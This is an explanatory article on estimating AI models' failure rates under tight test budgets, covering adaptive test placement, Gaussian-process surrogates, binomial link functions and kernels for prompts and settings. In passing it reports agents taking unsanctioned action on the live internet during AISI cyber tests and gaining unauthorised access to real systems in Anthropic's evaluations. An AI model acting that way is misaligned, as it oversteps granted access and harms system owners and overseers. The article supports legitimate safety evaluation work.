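# Adaptive placement of expensive AI evaluations to estimate failure rates

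## Estimating a failure rate when each test is expensive

Adaptive placement is a way of choosing tests for an AI model one at a time, using earlier results to help decide where the next test goes. It is useful when an evaluator wants to know how often a model fails, but the model can meet far more situations than anyone could try and each trial is so expensive that the evaluator can afford only a few hundred. Statisticians first developed most of the method for computer simulations of things like aircraft wings and epidemics, where a single run can also be slow and costly. Its use on language models is recent.

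The price of a test depends on what the model has to do in it. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one public comparison of AI agents (models that work through a task over many steps, using tools) cost about 40,000 dollars for 21,730 runs, a little under 2 dollars each. PaperBench, a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce a published machine-learning paper from scratch, costs far more, at about 400 dollars per attempt with OpenAI's model o1 and another 66 for an automated grader. Sometimes time is a tighter limit than money. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's model took about five hours to break into the hardest simulated computer network of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Two hundred such runs, one after another, would take six weeks. Some outputs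 also need a human reader, and *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on cheaper evaluation, lists expensive raters and slow model output as reasons the current practice is becoming unsustainable.

### Inputs, usage and failures

The input space is the set of all inputs x on which someone could test the model. Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website. An input is one customer message, such as a question about whether two painkillers are safe to take together, and the input space is every message a customer might type. The model fails on a message if its reply endorses a dangerous combination.

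An input can also be a configuration. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times in the summer of 2026, with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. For a study of that behaviour, x would be a list of settings: which network is used, whether internet access is on, whether the developer's misuse filters are on, and anything else a tester can vary, such as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) or the temperature (how randomly it chooses words).

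The failure function g(x) is the probability that the model fails when run once on x. A language model that samples its words may fail on an input in one run and not in the next. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (Baker, Barbillon and colleagues, 2020) reviews simulators whose output also varies between identical runs. For a deterministic simulator, g(x) can only be 0 or 1.

The usage distribution p(x) is how often each input is expected to occur. Weighting g by p gives the overall failure rate:

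$$S = \int g(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

For a finite list of equally likely prompts, the integral is the average of g over the list. Huang and colleagues write S the same way, except that they replace the probability g with a general score, such as the severity of an error. Booth and Renganathan (2025), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, use the same integral for deterministic simulators and call it α.

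A count of failures can differ from S because S depends on the usage distribution. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but all of those runs had internet access on and misuse filters off, a combination that the public does not get, and the figure pools seven models. AISI could not yet say how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. The usage distribution of a public product would put almost no weight on those conditions, so its S could be very different. Repeated runs at a single input are also informative about only that input, and leave the function's value elsewhere unknown. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest network in all 12 of its runs, by Constantin's count, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

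### Random sampling, the baseline

The simplest plan is to draw n inputs at random from p(x), run the model once on each and report the fraction that fail. Each run fails with probability S whatever the shape of g, so the estimate is right on average, and its standard error (the typical size of its miss) is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n}}$$

If S is 5% and n is 200, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so an interval of two standard errors either side runs from roughly 2% to 8%. That is wide if the decision depends on whether the model fails once in fifty conversations or once in twelve. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many tests.

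*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every evaluation score, and warns that the simple formula can understate it. Questions that come in related groups, such as several about the same passage, provide less information than the same number of independent questions. On two popular benchmarks, the corrected standard errors could be over three times as large as the simple formula's. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent tests.

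The usual interval also leans on a normal approximation, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The trouble is plainest when nothing fails. Put zero failures into the formula and the standard error comes out as zero, as though 200 clean runs had proved the model perfect. The sound calculation asks how large S could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean record:

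$$(1-S)^{200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad S \approx 1.5\%$$

If 200 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this limit. At the same confidence level, the exact calculation for the 12 successes out of 12 allows a true success rate on that network as low as 78%.

Rare failures are where random sampling becomes hopeless. A standard error of 1.5 points is tolerable when S is 5% and useless when S is 0.01%, so for small rates the error relative to S matters more. Setting the standard error to a tenth of S and solving for n gives

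$$n = \frac{100\,(1-S)}{S}$$

The costs in the table are based on two per-run figures from Hugging Face, about $1.84 for the average agent run and $466 for a graded PaperBench attempt. Both figures come from capability tests, but a safety test that needs an agent run of the same length would cost about as much.

| Overall failure rate S | Random tests for 10% relative error | Cost at 1.84 dollars a test | Cost at 466 dollars a test |
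|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,900 | 3,500 dollars | 885,000 dollars |
| 1% | 9,900 | 18,200 dollars | 4.6 million dollars |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 184,000 dollars | 47 million dollars |
| 0.01% | 999,900 | 1.8 million dollars | 466 million dollars |

Rates like those in the bottom row occur in practice. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. If each incident were one transcript, the rate would be about 1 in 47,000, but the search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident later turned up among them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses harmful outputs with probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion.

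Such rates matter because deployed models receive so many queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that these queries often outnumber evaluation queries by orders of magnitude, so testing can miss failures that users will encounter, even if the test inputs are perfectly representative. At S = 0.01%, a million queries produce about a hundred failures, while 200 random tests have a 2% chance of showing even one.

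Random sampling still has a great virtue, which is that the size of the input space appears nowhere in its formula. It assumes nothing about g either. A cleverer method has to get its advantage from somewhere, and splitting the variance of a single random test shows where:

$$S(1-S) = \int g(x)\,(1-g(x))\,p(x)\,dx \;+\; \int (g(x)-S)^2\,p(x)\,dx$$

The first term is the model's own randomness on a given input. The second comes from which inputs were drawn. If a chatbot fails on every message with probability 5%, the second term is zero because all inputs are equally likely to fail, and no placement of 200 tests can bring the standard error below 1.5 points. If a chatbot instead fails always and only on messages in a certain language, which make up 5% of usage, the first term is zero. An evaluator who suspected this pattern could determine S with a handful of tests inside and outside that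 group. Placement reduces the second term by learning which inputs fail. It can reduce the first only when the randomness is confined to a small part of the input space, where the evaluator can concentrate tests. In both cases the evaluator assumes that similar inputs fail at similar rates.

### Three goals and three placements

Finding where a model fails and estimating how often it fails call for tests in different places. For example, suppose the only setting is temperature, which runs from 0 to 1, with 95% of usage spread evenly below 0.3 and the other 5% spread evenly above it. Suppose also that g, the failure rate at a given temperature, is 1% up to 0.6, rises in a straight line to 90% at 0.8, and stays there. The overall failure rate is then 2.9%, and about two thirds of it comes from the 5% of usage above 0.3.

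An evaluator who wants only S should weigh each region by its usage. Misjudging g by one percentage point everywhere below 0.3 moves S by 0.95 of a point, while the same error above 0.3 moves it by only 0.05. This favours testing at low temperatures. But before any testing, the evaluator may have no idea whether g at high temperatures is nearly 0 or nearly 1, which alone leaves S uncertain by up to five percentage points. The first few tests at high temperatures are therefore quite useful, and later ones much less so.

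An evaluator who wants a map of g over the whole space has no such reason to favour the low end. An error at 0.9 counts as much as an error at 0.1, so the evaluator spreads the tests out. A map takes more tests than a single average, but it remains useful if the product changes and users move to higher temperatures, because the evaluator can apply new weights to it.

The third goal is to find the boundary of the failure region, which is the set of inputs where g (or a measured score) exceeds a chosen threshold. A developer deciding which temperatures to permit might set the threshold at 50%. In the example, g crosses this threshold at about 0.71. Once a few tests have roughly located this point, nearly all the remaining tests should go near it, because tests at 0.2 or 0.95 would only confirm which side of the boundary those settings are on.

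The goals can overlap. In the deterministic simulators that Booth and Renganathan study, g is 1 inside the failure region and 0 outside, so S can be computed from the exact boundary. They therefore start by searching for the boundary, but they found that this soon brings diminishing returns, at which point they use the remaining budget differently. The boundary is less useful for a model that fails at random, because inputs with a failure probability well below a 50% threshold can still produce most of the failures.

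### The sequential loop

The procedure is much the same whichever goal the evaluator has. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) and Booth and Renganathan both describe versions of it for simulators, and it applies to AI models with few changes.

1. Run a small initial design, a set of tests spread over the input space so that no large part of it goes unexamined.
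2. Fit a surrogate to the results. This is a cheap statistical model that predicts the outcome at untested inputs and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the values at any set of inputs as jointly normal.
3. Score the candidate inputs with an acquisition rule, a formula that expresses the goal, and pick the input with the best score.
4. Run the model on that input and grade the result.
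5. Add the result to the data and refit the surrogate.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop when the budget runs out.

Step 3 differs among the three goals. Huang and colleagues use one surrogate with two acquisition rules: one selects the input expected to reduce uncertainty about S the most, and the other selects inputs likely to cause failures. If the model behaves randomly, step 3 also involves choosing between trying a new input and rerunning an old one, a trade-off that Baker and colleagues call a challenging design issue.

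The tests this loop selects are not a random sample of usage, so the fraction that fail does not estimate S. If the rule favours inputs likely to fail and 80 of 200 tests fail, the model's failure rate is almost certainly not 40%. The evaluator can instead estimate S by averaging the surrogate's predictions over p(x), or by sampling with known probabilities and reweighting the results. Averaging the predictions carries any error in the surrogate into the estimate. Booth and Renganathan illustrate this with a two-dimensional test function. After 100 evenly spread runs, their surrogate tracked the true surface fairly well but classed some failing inputs as passes, so an estimate based on it alone would have been too low.

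Waiting for each result before choosing the next test also takes time, which matters when each run takes five hours. In Huang and colleagues' version, the rule for estimating S depends on which inputs have been tested, not on the results, so an evaluator can choose a whole batch in advance and run it in parallel. This works only while the surrogate's settings stay fixed, because new results that change those settings also change the choice of inputs.

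### Where the method comes from

Most of the tools for this problem come from the statistical study of computer experiments. In *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989) considered simulation codes that were too expensive to run freely. They proposed treating the unknown output as a draw from a random process, even though the programs were deterministic. This gives a predictor that is quick to compute, an uncertainty for each prediction, and a principled way to use those uncertainties to choose inputs. *Augmenting a simulation campaign for hybrid computer model and field data experiments* (2023) credits the same work with the integrated mean-squared error criterion, which averages the predictor's remaining uncertainty over the whole input space and favours tests that make this average small. Machine learning researchers reached similar ideas by asking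 which data a model should learn from. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), David MacKay showed that three different learning goals lead to three different criteria for selecting data. MacKay also identified what may be their main weakness, which is that all three assume the true answer is among the hypotheses under consideration. Over the next few years, researchers turned such criteria into working procedures for neural networks and simpler statistical models.

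That work used the data to train a model. In 2021, Jannik Kossen and colleagues applied the idea to testing a finished model and called it active testing. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to language models on text-classification tasks, with estimation errors typically 25% to 50% lower than under random sampling. Huang and colleagues then used Gaussian processes to evaluate generative models. They report that on benchmarks of reasoning, safety and classification, their method needed 8 to 65 times fewer tests than competing methods to come within one percentage point of the true score. Much of that saving comes from information outside the test budget, because their surrogate starts from the results of earlier evaluations of other models.

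## Gaussian-process surrogates: predicting failure at untested inputs

A Gaussian process, the usual surrogate in the sequential loop, treats the unknown failure function g as random. Before any test, the evaluator specifies roughly what values g could take and how strongly its values at different inputs are correlated. Each test result then makes some possible versions of g more plausible and others less.

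### The mean and the kernel

A Gaussian process (GP) treats the values at any finite set of inputs as jointly normal, so a mean function and a kernel specify it completely. The mean function μ(x) is the value expected at x before testing, and the kernel k(x, x') is the prior covariance between the values at x and x'. Most modelling choices concern the kernel. Gramacy (2020), in *Chapter 5 Gaussian Process Regression*, notes that the default for computer experiments is a mean of zero, sometimes after subtracting a middle value from the data.

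The most familiar kernel is the squared exponential:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The signal variance σ_f² is the prior variance of g at any single input. If it is 0.01, the prior standard deviation is 0.10, so the evaluator expects g to lie within about 20 percentage points of the mean. The length-scale ℓ controls how quickly the covariance fades with distance. At a separation of one length-scale the correlation is 0.61, at two it is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01. A long length-scale therefore describes a failure rate that drifts slowly as the setting changes, and a short one describes a rate that can go up and down several times across the same range. (Some software, including Gramacy's, writes the denominator as a single number θ, so a length-scale of 0.3 here is a θ of 0.18 there.)

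Functions drawn from this GP are extremely smooth, with derivatives of every order. Few real relationships are that smooth, and a common alternative is the Matérn family, which has an extra parameter for roughness. Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2018), in *Probabilistic Bisection with Spatial Metamodels*, use its 5/2 member, whose functions have only two derivatives:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2\left(1+\frac{\sqrt5\,r}{\ell}+\frac{5r^2}{3\ell^2}\right)e^{-\sqrt5\,r/\ell}, \qquad r=|x-x'|$$

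Its correlation at one length-scale is 0.52, a little lower than the squared exponential's, so a test is slightly less informative about nearby inputs. Both kernels are stationary, so the correlation between two inputs depends only on their separation. A later section deals with failure rates that break this assumption. When x has several settings, each can have its own length-scale. For example, the failure rate might change slowly with temperature and quickly with the number of tools available.

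The third parameter, the noise variance σ_n², describes how far observed results tend to fall from g(x). It lets the fitted curve pass near the data points without going through every one. Without a noise term, a GP interpolates the data exactly. That suits a deterministic simulator but not an AI model that failed in a single run, because the surrogate would put the failure rate at that input at exactly 100%.

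### The posterior

Suppose the evaluator has tested n inputs. Let y be the list of observed failure fractions, μ_n the list of prior means at those inputs, K the n × n matrix of prior covariances between them, and N a diagonal matrix of their noise variances. For an untested input x, let k_n(x) be the list of prior covariances between x and each tested input. The posterior mean and variance of g(x) are

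$$m_n(x) = \mu(x) + k_n(x)^\top (K+N)^{-1}(y-\mu_n)$$

$$v_n(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^\top (K+N)^{-1}k_n(x)$$

Both formulas come from the standard rule for conditioning one part of a normal vector on the rest. In the formula for the mean, y − μ_n is the difference between the results and their prior means. The inverse matrix discounts those differences for noise and redundancy, since two tests at nearly the same input provide less information than two tests far apart. Multiplying by k_n(x) then applies the discounted differences to the prediction at x, weighting each by the covariance between x and that test. In the formula for the variance, k(x, x) is the prior variance, and the second term is the reduction due to the tests.

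If x is many length-scales from every test, k_n(x) is close to zero and both formulas return the prior. Gramacy considers this an advantage because the model behaves predictably far from the data, whereas a fitted polynomial can shoot off in any direction. The risk for a safety evaluator is that the failure rate reported for a region with no tests nearby is just the prior mean, which the evaluator chose.

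Only the first formula depends on the results y, so an evaluator can choose a batch of tests in advance as long as the parameters, including the noise variances, stay fixed. The second formula gives the variance of g(x) itself. The variance of an observed failure fraction at x would be larger by the noise variance of that measurement.

### One update

In a simple example, a model has one setting, temperature, which ranges from 0 to 1. The evaluator expects a failure rate of about 10% everywhere, so the prior mean is 0.10. The prior variance is 0.01, and the kernel is a squared exponential with a length-scale of 0.3. The evaluator then runs the model 20 times at temperature 0.2, and 8 of the runs fail.

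The observed fraction is 0.40. A single pass/fail run with that failure rate has variance 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the average of 20 runs has a noise variance of 0.24 / 20 = 0.012. With only one tested input, the matrices shrink to single numbers. At temperature 0.2,

$$m = 0.10 + \frac{0.01}{0.01+0.012}\,(0.40-0.10) \approx 0.24$$

$$v = 0.01 - \frac{0.01^2}{0.01+0.012} \approx 0.0055$$

The standard deviation has fallen from 0.10 to 0.074. The posterior mean moves a little under half the way from 10% to 40% because the prior variance is slightly smaller than the noise variance. An evaluator who thinks this shift is too small disagrees with the prior, whose standard deviation of 0.10 puts a rate of 40% three standard deviations above the mean. A larger signal variance would give the data more weight.

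At temperature 0.5, one length-scale away, the prior covariance with the tested input is 0.01 × 0.61 = 0.0061. Substituting this into the numerators gives a mean of about 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.091. The 20 runs at 0.2 have raised the predicted failure rate at 0.5 by eight percentage points, although nobody has run the model there. At temperature 0.9 the correlation is only 0.07, so the mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation is still 0.10 to two decimal places.

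The relationship between failure rates at 0.2 and 0.5 is an assumption built into the kernel, and the calculation doesn't test it. The kernel family matters much less here than the length-scale. With the Matérn-5/2 kernel and the same parameters, the prediction at 0.5 would be 17%, and with a length-scale of 0.1 it would be barely above 10%.

### Fitting the parameters

Evaluators seldom know the length-scale or the signal variance in advance, so they usually estimate them from the same tests. The standard tool is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that the GP assigns to the observed results, averaged over all the functions it allows. Its logarithm is

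$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12 (y-\mu_n)^\top (K+N)^{-1}(y-\mu_n) - \tfrac12\log|K+N| - \tfrac n2\log 2\pi$$

The first term is higher for parameters under which the results are less surprising. On its own, it would be highest for an enormous variance, under which nothing is surprising. The second term penalises this, because the determinant |K + N| grows with the range of data sets that the GP could have produced. In *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (2022), Rasmussen calls this an automatic Occam's razor. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters with the highest marginal likelihood. Zhu and Li (2026) explain in *Fast and Provably Accurate Sequential Designs using Hilbert Space Gaussian Processes* that the best signal variance has a formula once the length-scale and the noise-to-signal ratio are fixed, but those two require a numerical search.

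A wrong signal variance can make a GP's error bars wrong while barely affecting its predictions. Gramacy fits a GP to eight noise-free points on a sine wave of amplitude 5, using a signal variance suited to functions with an amplitude of about 2. The predicted curve is almost perfect, but the error bars are too narrow, and near the edges the true curve lies well outside them. An evaluator who looked only at the predictions would miss the problem, which matters because an acquisition rule uses the error bars to place the next test.

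Separating signal from noise is even harder with few data. Suppose an evaluator has one score at each of the temperatures 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the scores alternate between high and low. The failure function might swing up and down with a length-scale of 0.05 and no noise in the scores, or it might be flat, with all of the scatter due to noise. With a length-scale of 0.05, tests 0.2 apart have a correlation of about 0.0003, so K + N is practically the same multiple of the identity matrix under either explanation. The marginal likelihood is therefore practically the same too, and the evaluator can't tell from these five scores which explanation is right.

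If the scatter is signal, the surrogate treats the five scores as exact and is no more certain about the failure rate at 0.4 than before. If it is noise, the surrogate predicts a constant failure rate with almost no uncertainty anywhere. More data usually help distinguish the two explanations, but not always quickly. The likelihood can also have more than one peak, and maximum likelihood selects only one of them. Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, describes such peaks as different interpretations of the same data.

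Sauer, Gramacy and Higdon (2021), in *Active Learning for Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates*, fit a stationary GP to a one-dimensional test function that is wiggly in some places and flat in others. The maximum-likelihood fit followed the noise in the flat part, producing spurious bumps, and the acquisition rule then discouraged tests there. They prefer posterior sampling, which puts a prior on the length-scale and noise level, draws many plausible combinations by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC, a family of algorithms for sampling from a distribution that is hard to write down) and averages the predictions over the draws. The error bars widen where the draws disagree. On the same function, sampling removed the overfitting, but the stationary GP still could not model one part of the function as wigglier than the other.

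Repeated runs distinguish real variation from noise more directly. If the five scores reflect a real swing, a second run at temperature 0.3 should give about the same score as the first, whereas if they reflect noise, it may not. With pass/fail data, the evaluator also does not have to estimate the noise as a free parameter, because the failure rate and the number of runs determine it. For example, if the failure rate is near 40%, the rate measured from twenty runs has a noise variance of about 0.012, whatever the length-scale. This does not help with single runs at widely spaced inputs, because one failure could mean either that the model always fails at that input or that it failed by chance.

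### The cost of the calculation

Solving a linear system with the matrix K + N takes time that grows with the cube of its number of rows, and storing the matrix takes memory that grows with the square. A maximum-likelihood search repeats the solve at each step. In one of Gramacy's examples, fitting two parameters took 65 likelihood evaluations with approximate derivatives and 10 with exact ones. Posterior sampling can require thousands of evaluations.

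This hardly matters for the budgets considered here. The cube of 200 is 8 million, and a laptop can do that many operations in a fraction of a second. Even thousands of repetitions take little time compared with an agent run that lasts hours. Computation becomes an obstacle at tens of thousands of results, since 20,000 results need a million times as much of it as 200.

Repeated runs also take less computation to process than new inputs. Binois, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Replication or exploration?*, use the fact that an evaluator can replace all the runs at one input with their average, divide the noise variance by the number of runs, and get identical predictions. In the worked example, one observation with noise variance 0.012 represented 20 runs. With this averaging, the matrix has one row per distinct input. For 200 runs spread over 10 inputs, the cube of the number of rows falls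 from 8 million to 1,000.

### Pass/fail results in a Gaussian model

A single run of a safety test usually produces a 0 or a 1, so its result isn't normally distributed. The simplest approach is to ignore this, as Huang and colleagues do. They score each failure as 1 and each success as 0, and fit a GP as though these scores were g(x) plus normal noise of constant variance. The same approximation was milder in the worked example, because the average of 20 runs is much closer to normally distributed than the result of a single run.

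The approximation keeps the posterior formulas exact and easy to compute, but it allows failure rates below 0% or above 100%. In the example, a prior mean of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10 puts 16% of the probability on rates below zero. Even the posterior mean can be negative. If the model had failed in 16 of 20 runs at temperature 0.2 and in none of 20 runs at 0.4, the surrogate with the same prior would extrapolate the downward trend and predict a failure rate of about −3% at 0.6. A steep upward trend can also produce a prediction above 100%.

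Replacing negative values with zero biases the average upward. If an evaluator draws possible failure rates from that prior and sets the negative ones to zero, their average rises from 10% to 10.8%. An error of 0.8 percentage points is tolerable when the true rate is 10%, but it would be eight times as large as a true rate of 0.1%.

The noise variance is also hard to set. A pass/fail run has variance g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when the model fails half the time and about 0.01 when it fails once in a hundred, so a constant noise variance will be wrong at some inputs. Calculating it from the observed fraction, as the example did, works badly when that fraction is near 0 or 1. If none of 20 runs fail, the formula gives a noise variance of zero, and the surrogate predicts a failure rate of exactly zero at that input, with no uncertainty. This is the same problem as a standard error of zero when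 no runs fail. One fix is to add an imaginary success and an imaginary failure before calculating the noise, which gives a variance of about 0.002. The surrogate then predicts a failure rate of 2%, but the range within two standard deviations still runs from −7% to 10%.

### Links and binomial counts

The alternative is to put the GP on a scale with no limits and convert to probabilities afterwards. Let φ be a latent function, meaning one that nobody observes directly, and give φ the GP prior. With the logistic link,

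$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\varphi(x)}}$$

which lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of φ. If the evaluator runs the model a_i times on input x_i, the number of failures B_i has a binomial distribution:

$$B_i \sim \mathrm{Binomial}\big(a_i,\; g(x_i)\big)$$

Rodriguez and Ludkovski use this model to find where a noisy function crosses zero, and test it on synthetic functions and an option-pricing problem. The formula does not assume normality and needs no separate noise parameter, because the binomial distribution already determines the noise at each failure rate. A single pass/fail run is the case a_i = 1. The count carries as much information about g(x_i) as the list of individual outcomes, so repeated runs save computation here too.

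The probit link replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution Φ. The two are similar for rates near 50% but differ in the tails. A latent value of −4 gives a failure rate of 1.8% under the logistic link and 0.003% under the probit. As Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008) point out in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, the probit therefore penalises badly wrong predictions more heavily, so one failure in a region that looked safe will tend to move a probit surrogate further than a logistic one. The probit has the advantage of an exact formula for the average failure probability at an input. If the latent value there is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, the average is Φ(m / √(1 + v)).

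The table compares the worked example with a logistic version that uses the same kernel correlations. The logistic prior is also centered on 10%, and its latent standard deviation is 1, which gives a prior range of about 1% to 45%. The ranges extend two standard deviations either side of the central value. For the logistic model, they are calculated on the latent scale and then converted to probabilities.

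| Temperature | Gaussian model: mean and range | Logistic model: median and range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (8 failures in 20) | 24% (9% to 38%) | 33% (17% to 53%) |
| 0.5 | 18% (0% to 37%) | 21% (5% to 59%) |
| 0.9 | 11% (−9% to 31%) | 11% (2% to 47%) |

The logistic model moves further towards the observed 40% because its prior allows higher rates. Its ranges stay between 0% and 100% and extend further above the central estimate than below it, which makes sense for an estimate as low as 11% because there is much more room above it. For 20 runs with no failures, the model gives a central estimate of 4% and a range of 1% to 17%.

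The overall failure rate S is an average of failure probabilities, so estimating it requires the mean of g(x) at each input. Converting the mean of φ to a probability gives the median of g(x) instead. For the logistic prior in the table, the median is 10% but the mean is about 13% because the distribution has a long upper tail. Averaging medians over the usage distribution would underestimate S, most of all where there are few tests.

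### Approximating the posterior

With a link function, the posterior of φ is no longer normal and has no exact formula. MCMC can sample from it to any accuracy, given enough time. The faster methods approximate it with a normal distribution, which they choose in different ways. Laplace's method, used for the logistic column in the table, finds the most probable φ and matches the curvature of the posterior there. Expectation propagation works through the observations repeatedly, adjusting the approximation until its means and variances agree with those implied by each observation. Variational methods optimise a bound on the marginal likelihood or a measure of mismatch with the posterior.

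Laplace's method is weaker than expectation propagation. It centres its approximation on the posterior's peak, which can be far from the mean when the posterior is lopsided. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, argued in theory and confirmed in experiments that expectation propagation is better, and found its results surprisingly close to those of a sophisticated MCMC scheme. Nickisch and Rasmussen extended the comparison to more methods. In a small example with two observations, they measured each approximation's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior, which is zero for a perfect match. The divergence was 0.557 for Laplace's method, 0.118 for expectation propagation (the same as for the best possible normal approximation), and 3.546 for one of the variational methods. They recommend expectation propagation almost always,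 unless computing time is very short.

With a few hundred results, expectation propagation is computationally practical, and so is MCMC as a check on it. But under a link function, the posterior variance depends on the results as well as the inputs, because a run is most informative about φ when g is near one half. The evaluator can therefore no longer calculate exactly what a proposed test will contribute before seeing its outcome. The average of g over the usage distribution also no longer has a closed-form formula, so the evaluator has to estimate it by drawing many latent functions, converting each one to failure rates and averaging.

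### A comparison on language models

Huang and colleagues kept the Gaussian model for pass/fail scores because their method uses exact formulas for estimating S and for learning a prior from other models' results. A Bernoulli likelihood with a probit link would rule out both formulas. Huang and colleagues argue that the approximations needed to replace them introduce their own errors, which may defeat the purpose of modelling binary data accurately.

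They also tried the alternative, a standard GP classifier with Laplace's method, as described in the textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006). The task was to estimate the error rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1% of a benchmark's questions. The classifier's estimate was off by 0.165 (16.5 percentage points) on StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps of reasoning, and by 0.052 on SVAMP, which consists of arithmetic word problems. The figures below are from the same benchmarks and budget.

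| Method | Error on StrategyQA | Error on SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| GP classifier, Laplace's method | 0.165 | 0.052 |
| Random sampling | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Gaussian model, unadjusted text features | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Gaussian model, text features tuned on past results | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Gaussian model, other models' scores as features | 0.011 | 0.005 |

The classifier did much worse than random sampling on StrategyQA and slightly better on SVAMP. The Gaussian model's results suggest that the choice of likelihood was not the main influence on accuracy. Changing the features, which determine which inputs count as similar, reduced the Gaussian model's error on StrategyQA by a factor of more than ten.

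The comparison is weak evidence about link functions in general, because it covers only one model and two benchmarks and uses the approximation that both Kuss and Rasmussen and Nickisch and Rasmussen had found inadequate. Huang and colleagues say that firm conclusions require more work on learning priors for GP classifiers. They were also estimating an average over a whole benchmark, where overestimates on some questions can offset underestimates on others. An evaluator who needs the failure rate at one setting can't rely on errors cancelling and can't use a prediction of −3%.

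They also tested a cruder fix, rounding every prediction to 0 or 1 before averaging, since the true scores take only those values. This helped in some cases but made the estimates much worse in others. On a set of professional law questions, it raised the error of their best variant from 0.006 to 0.083. For example, if the surrogate gives each of 100 questions a 30% chance of failure, the estimated failure rate is 30%, but rounding reduces it to zero.

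## Turning prompts and settings into points that can be compared

The choice of features mattered so much in that comparison because a kernel turns the distance between two inputs into a correlation between their failure rates, and the evaluator has to define that distance. This is easy for temperature, but two customer messages have no natural distance between them.

### Numbers and categories

Numeric settings are already on a scale, but they may need rescaling. Suppose an evaluator varies an agent's step limit from 10 to 1,000. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 probably changes the agent's behaviour more than raising it from 910 to 920, but a stationary kernel treats the two changes as equal. Taking the logarithm of the limit fixes this.

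A setting such as the set of available tools has unordered values, called levels. *Group kernels for Gaussian process metamodels with categorical inputs*, a 2018 paper, points out that a kernel on such a setting is a matrix with a covariance for each pair of levels. The matrix must be positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the levels' failure rates has a negative variance. Evaluators usually multiply the resulting correlation by the one from the numeric settings. If two tool sets have a correlation of 0.5 and two temperatures one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, two configurations that differ in both ways have a correlation of 0.30.

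The matrix is hard to fill in from a few tests, since ten system prompts already make 45 pairs. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012), a study of how long programs take to run, uses only one parameter per setting. Whenever two configurations differ in that setting, their correlation shrinks by the same factor. This leaves few parameters to estimate, but it treats adding a command line to web search as just as big a change as removing web search and having no tools at all.

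One-hot encoding looks more flexible. It replaces each level with a list of zeros containing a single one, and applies an ordinary kernel with a separate length-scale θ for each level. But Carpintero Perez, Da Veiga and Garnier (2025), in *A reproducible comparative study of categorical kernels for Gaussian process regression*, show how little this achieves. With a squared exponential kernel, the correlation between two different levels z and z' is only a product of one number for each:

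$$\mathrm{corr}(z,z') = a_z\,a_{z'}, \qquad a_z = e^{-1/(2\theta_z^2)} \le 1$$

Suppose a model behaves similarly with no tools and with a calculator (correlation 0.9), and similarly with web search and with web search plus a command line (also 0.9). One-hot encoding gives each setting a factor no greater than 1, and the correlation between two settings is the product of their factors, so all four factors must be at least 0.9. The encoding then forces the correlation between no tools and web search to be at least 0.81, even if the model behaves completely differently once it is online. One-hot encoding therefore can't represent two groups of settings that are similar within each group but unrelated to each other.

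Latent-variable kernels place each level of a setting, such as each system prompt, at a point in a plane and learn the positions from the results, which takes 17 parameters for ten levels. Nested kernels sort the levels into groups and use different covariances within and between groups. Carpintero Perez and colleagues compared the options on standard test problems, none of which involved AI models, and nested kernels clearly did best where the levels had known groups. Evaluators often know the groups, such as tool sets with and without internet access. Where the groups were unknown, clustering the levels by the distribution of results at each one also worked better than the alternatives. In a safety evaluation, estimating those distributions with ten runs on each of ten system prompts would use half of a 200-test budget.

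### Prompts as embeddings

The evaluator usually converts free text, which has no fixed set of levels, into an embedding. This is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from the text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The evaluator then applies an ordinary kernel to the lists.

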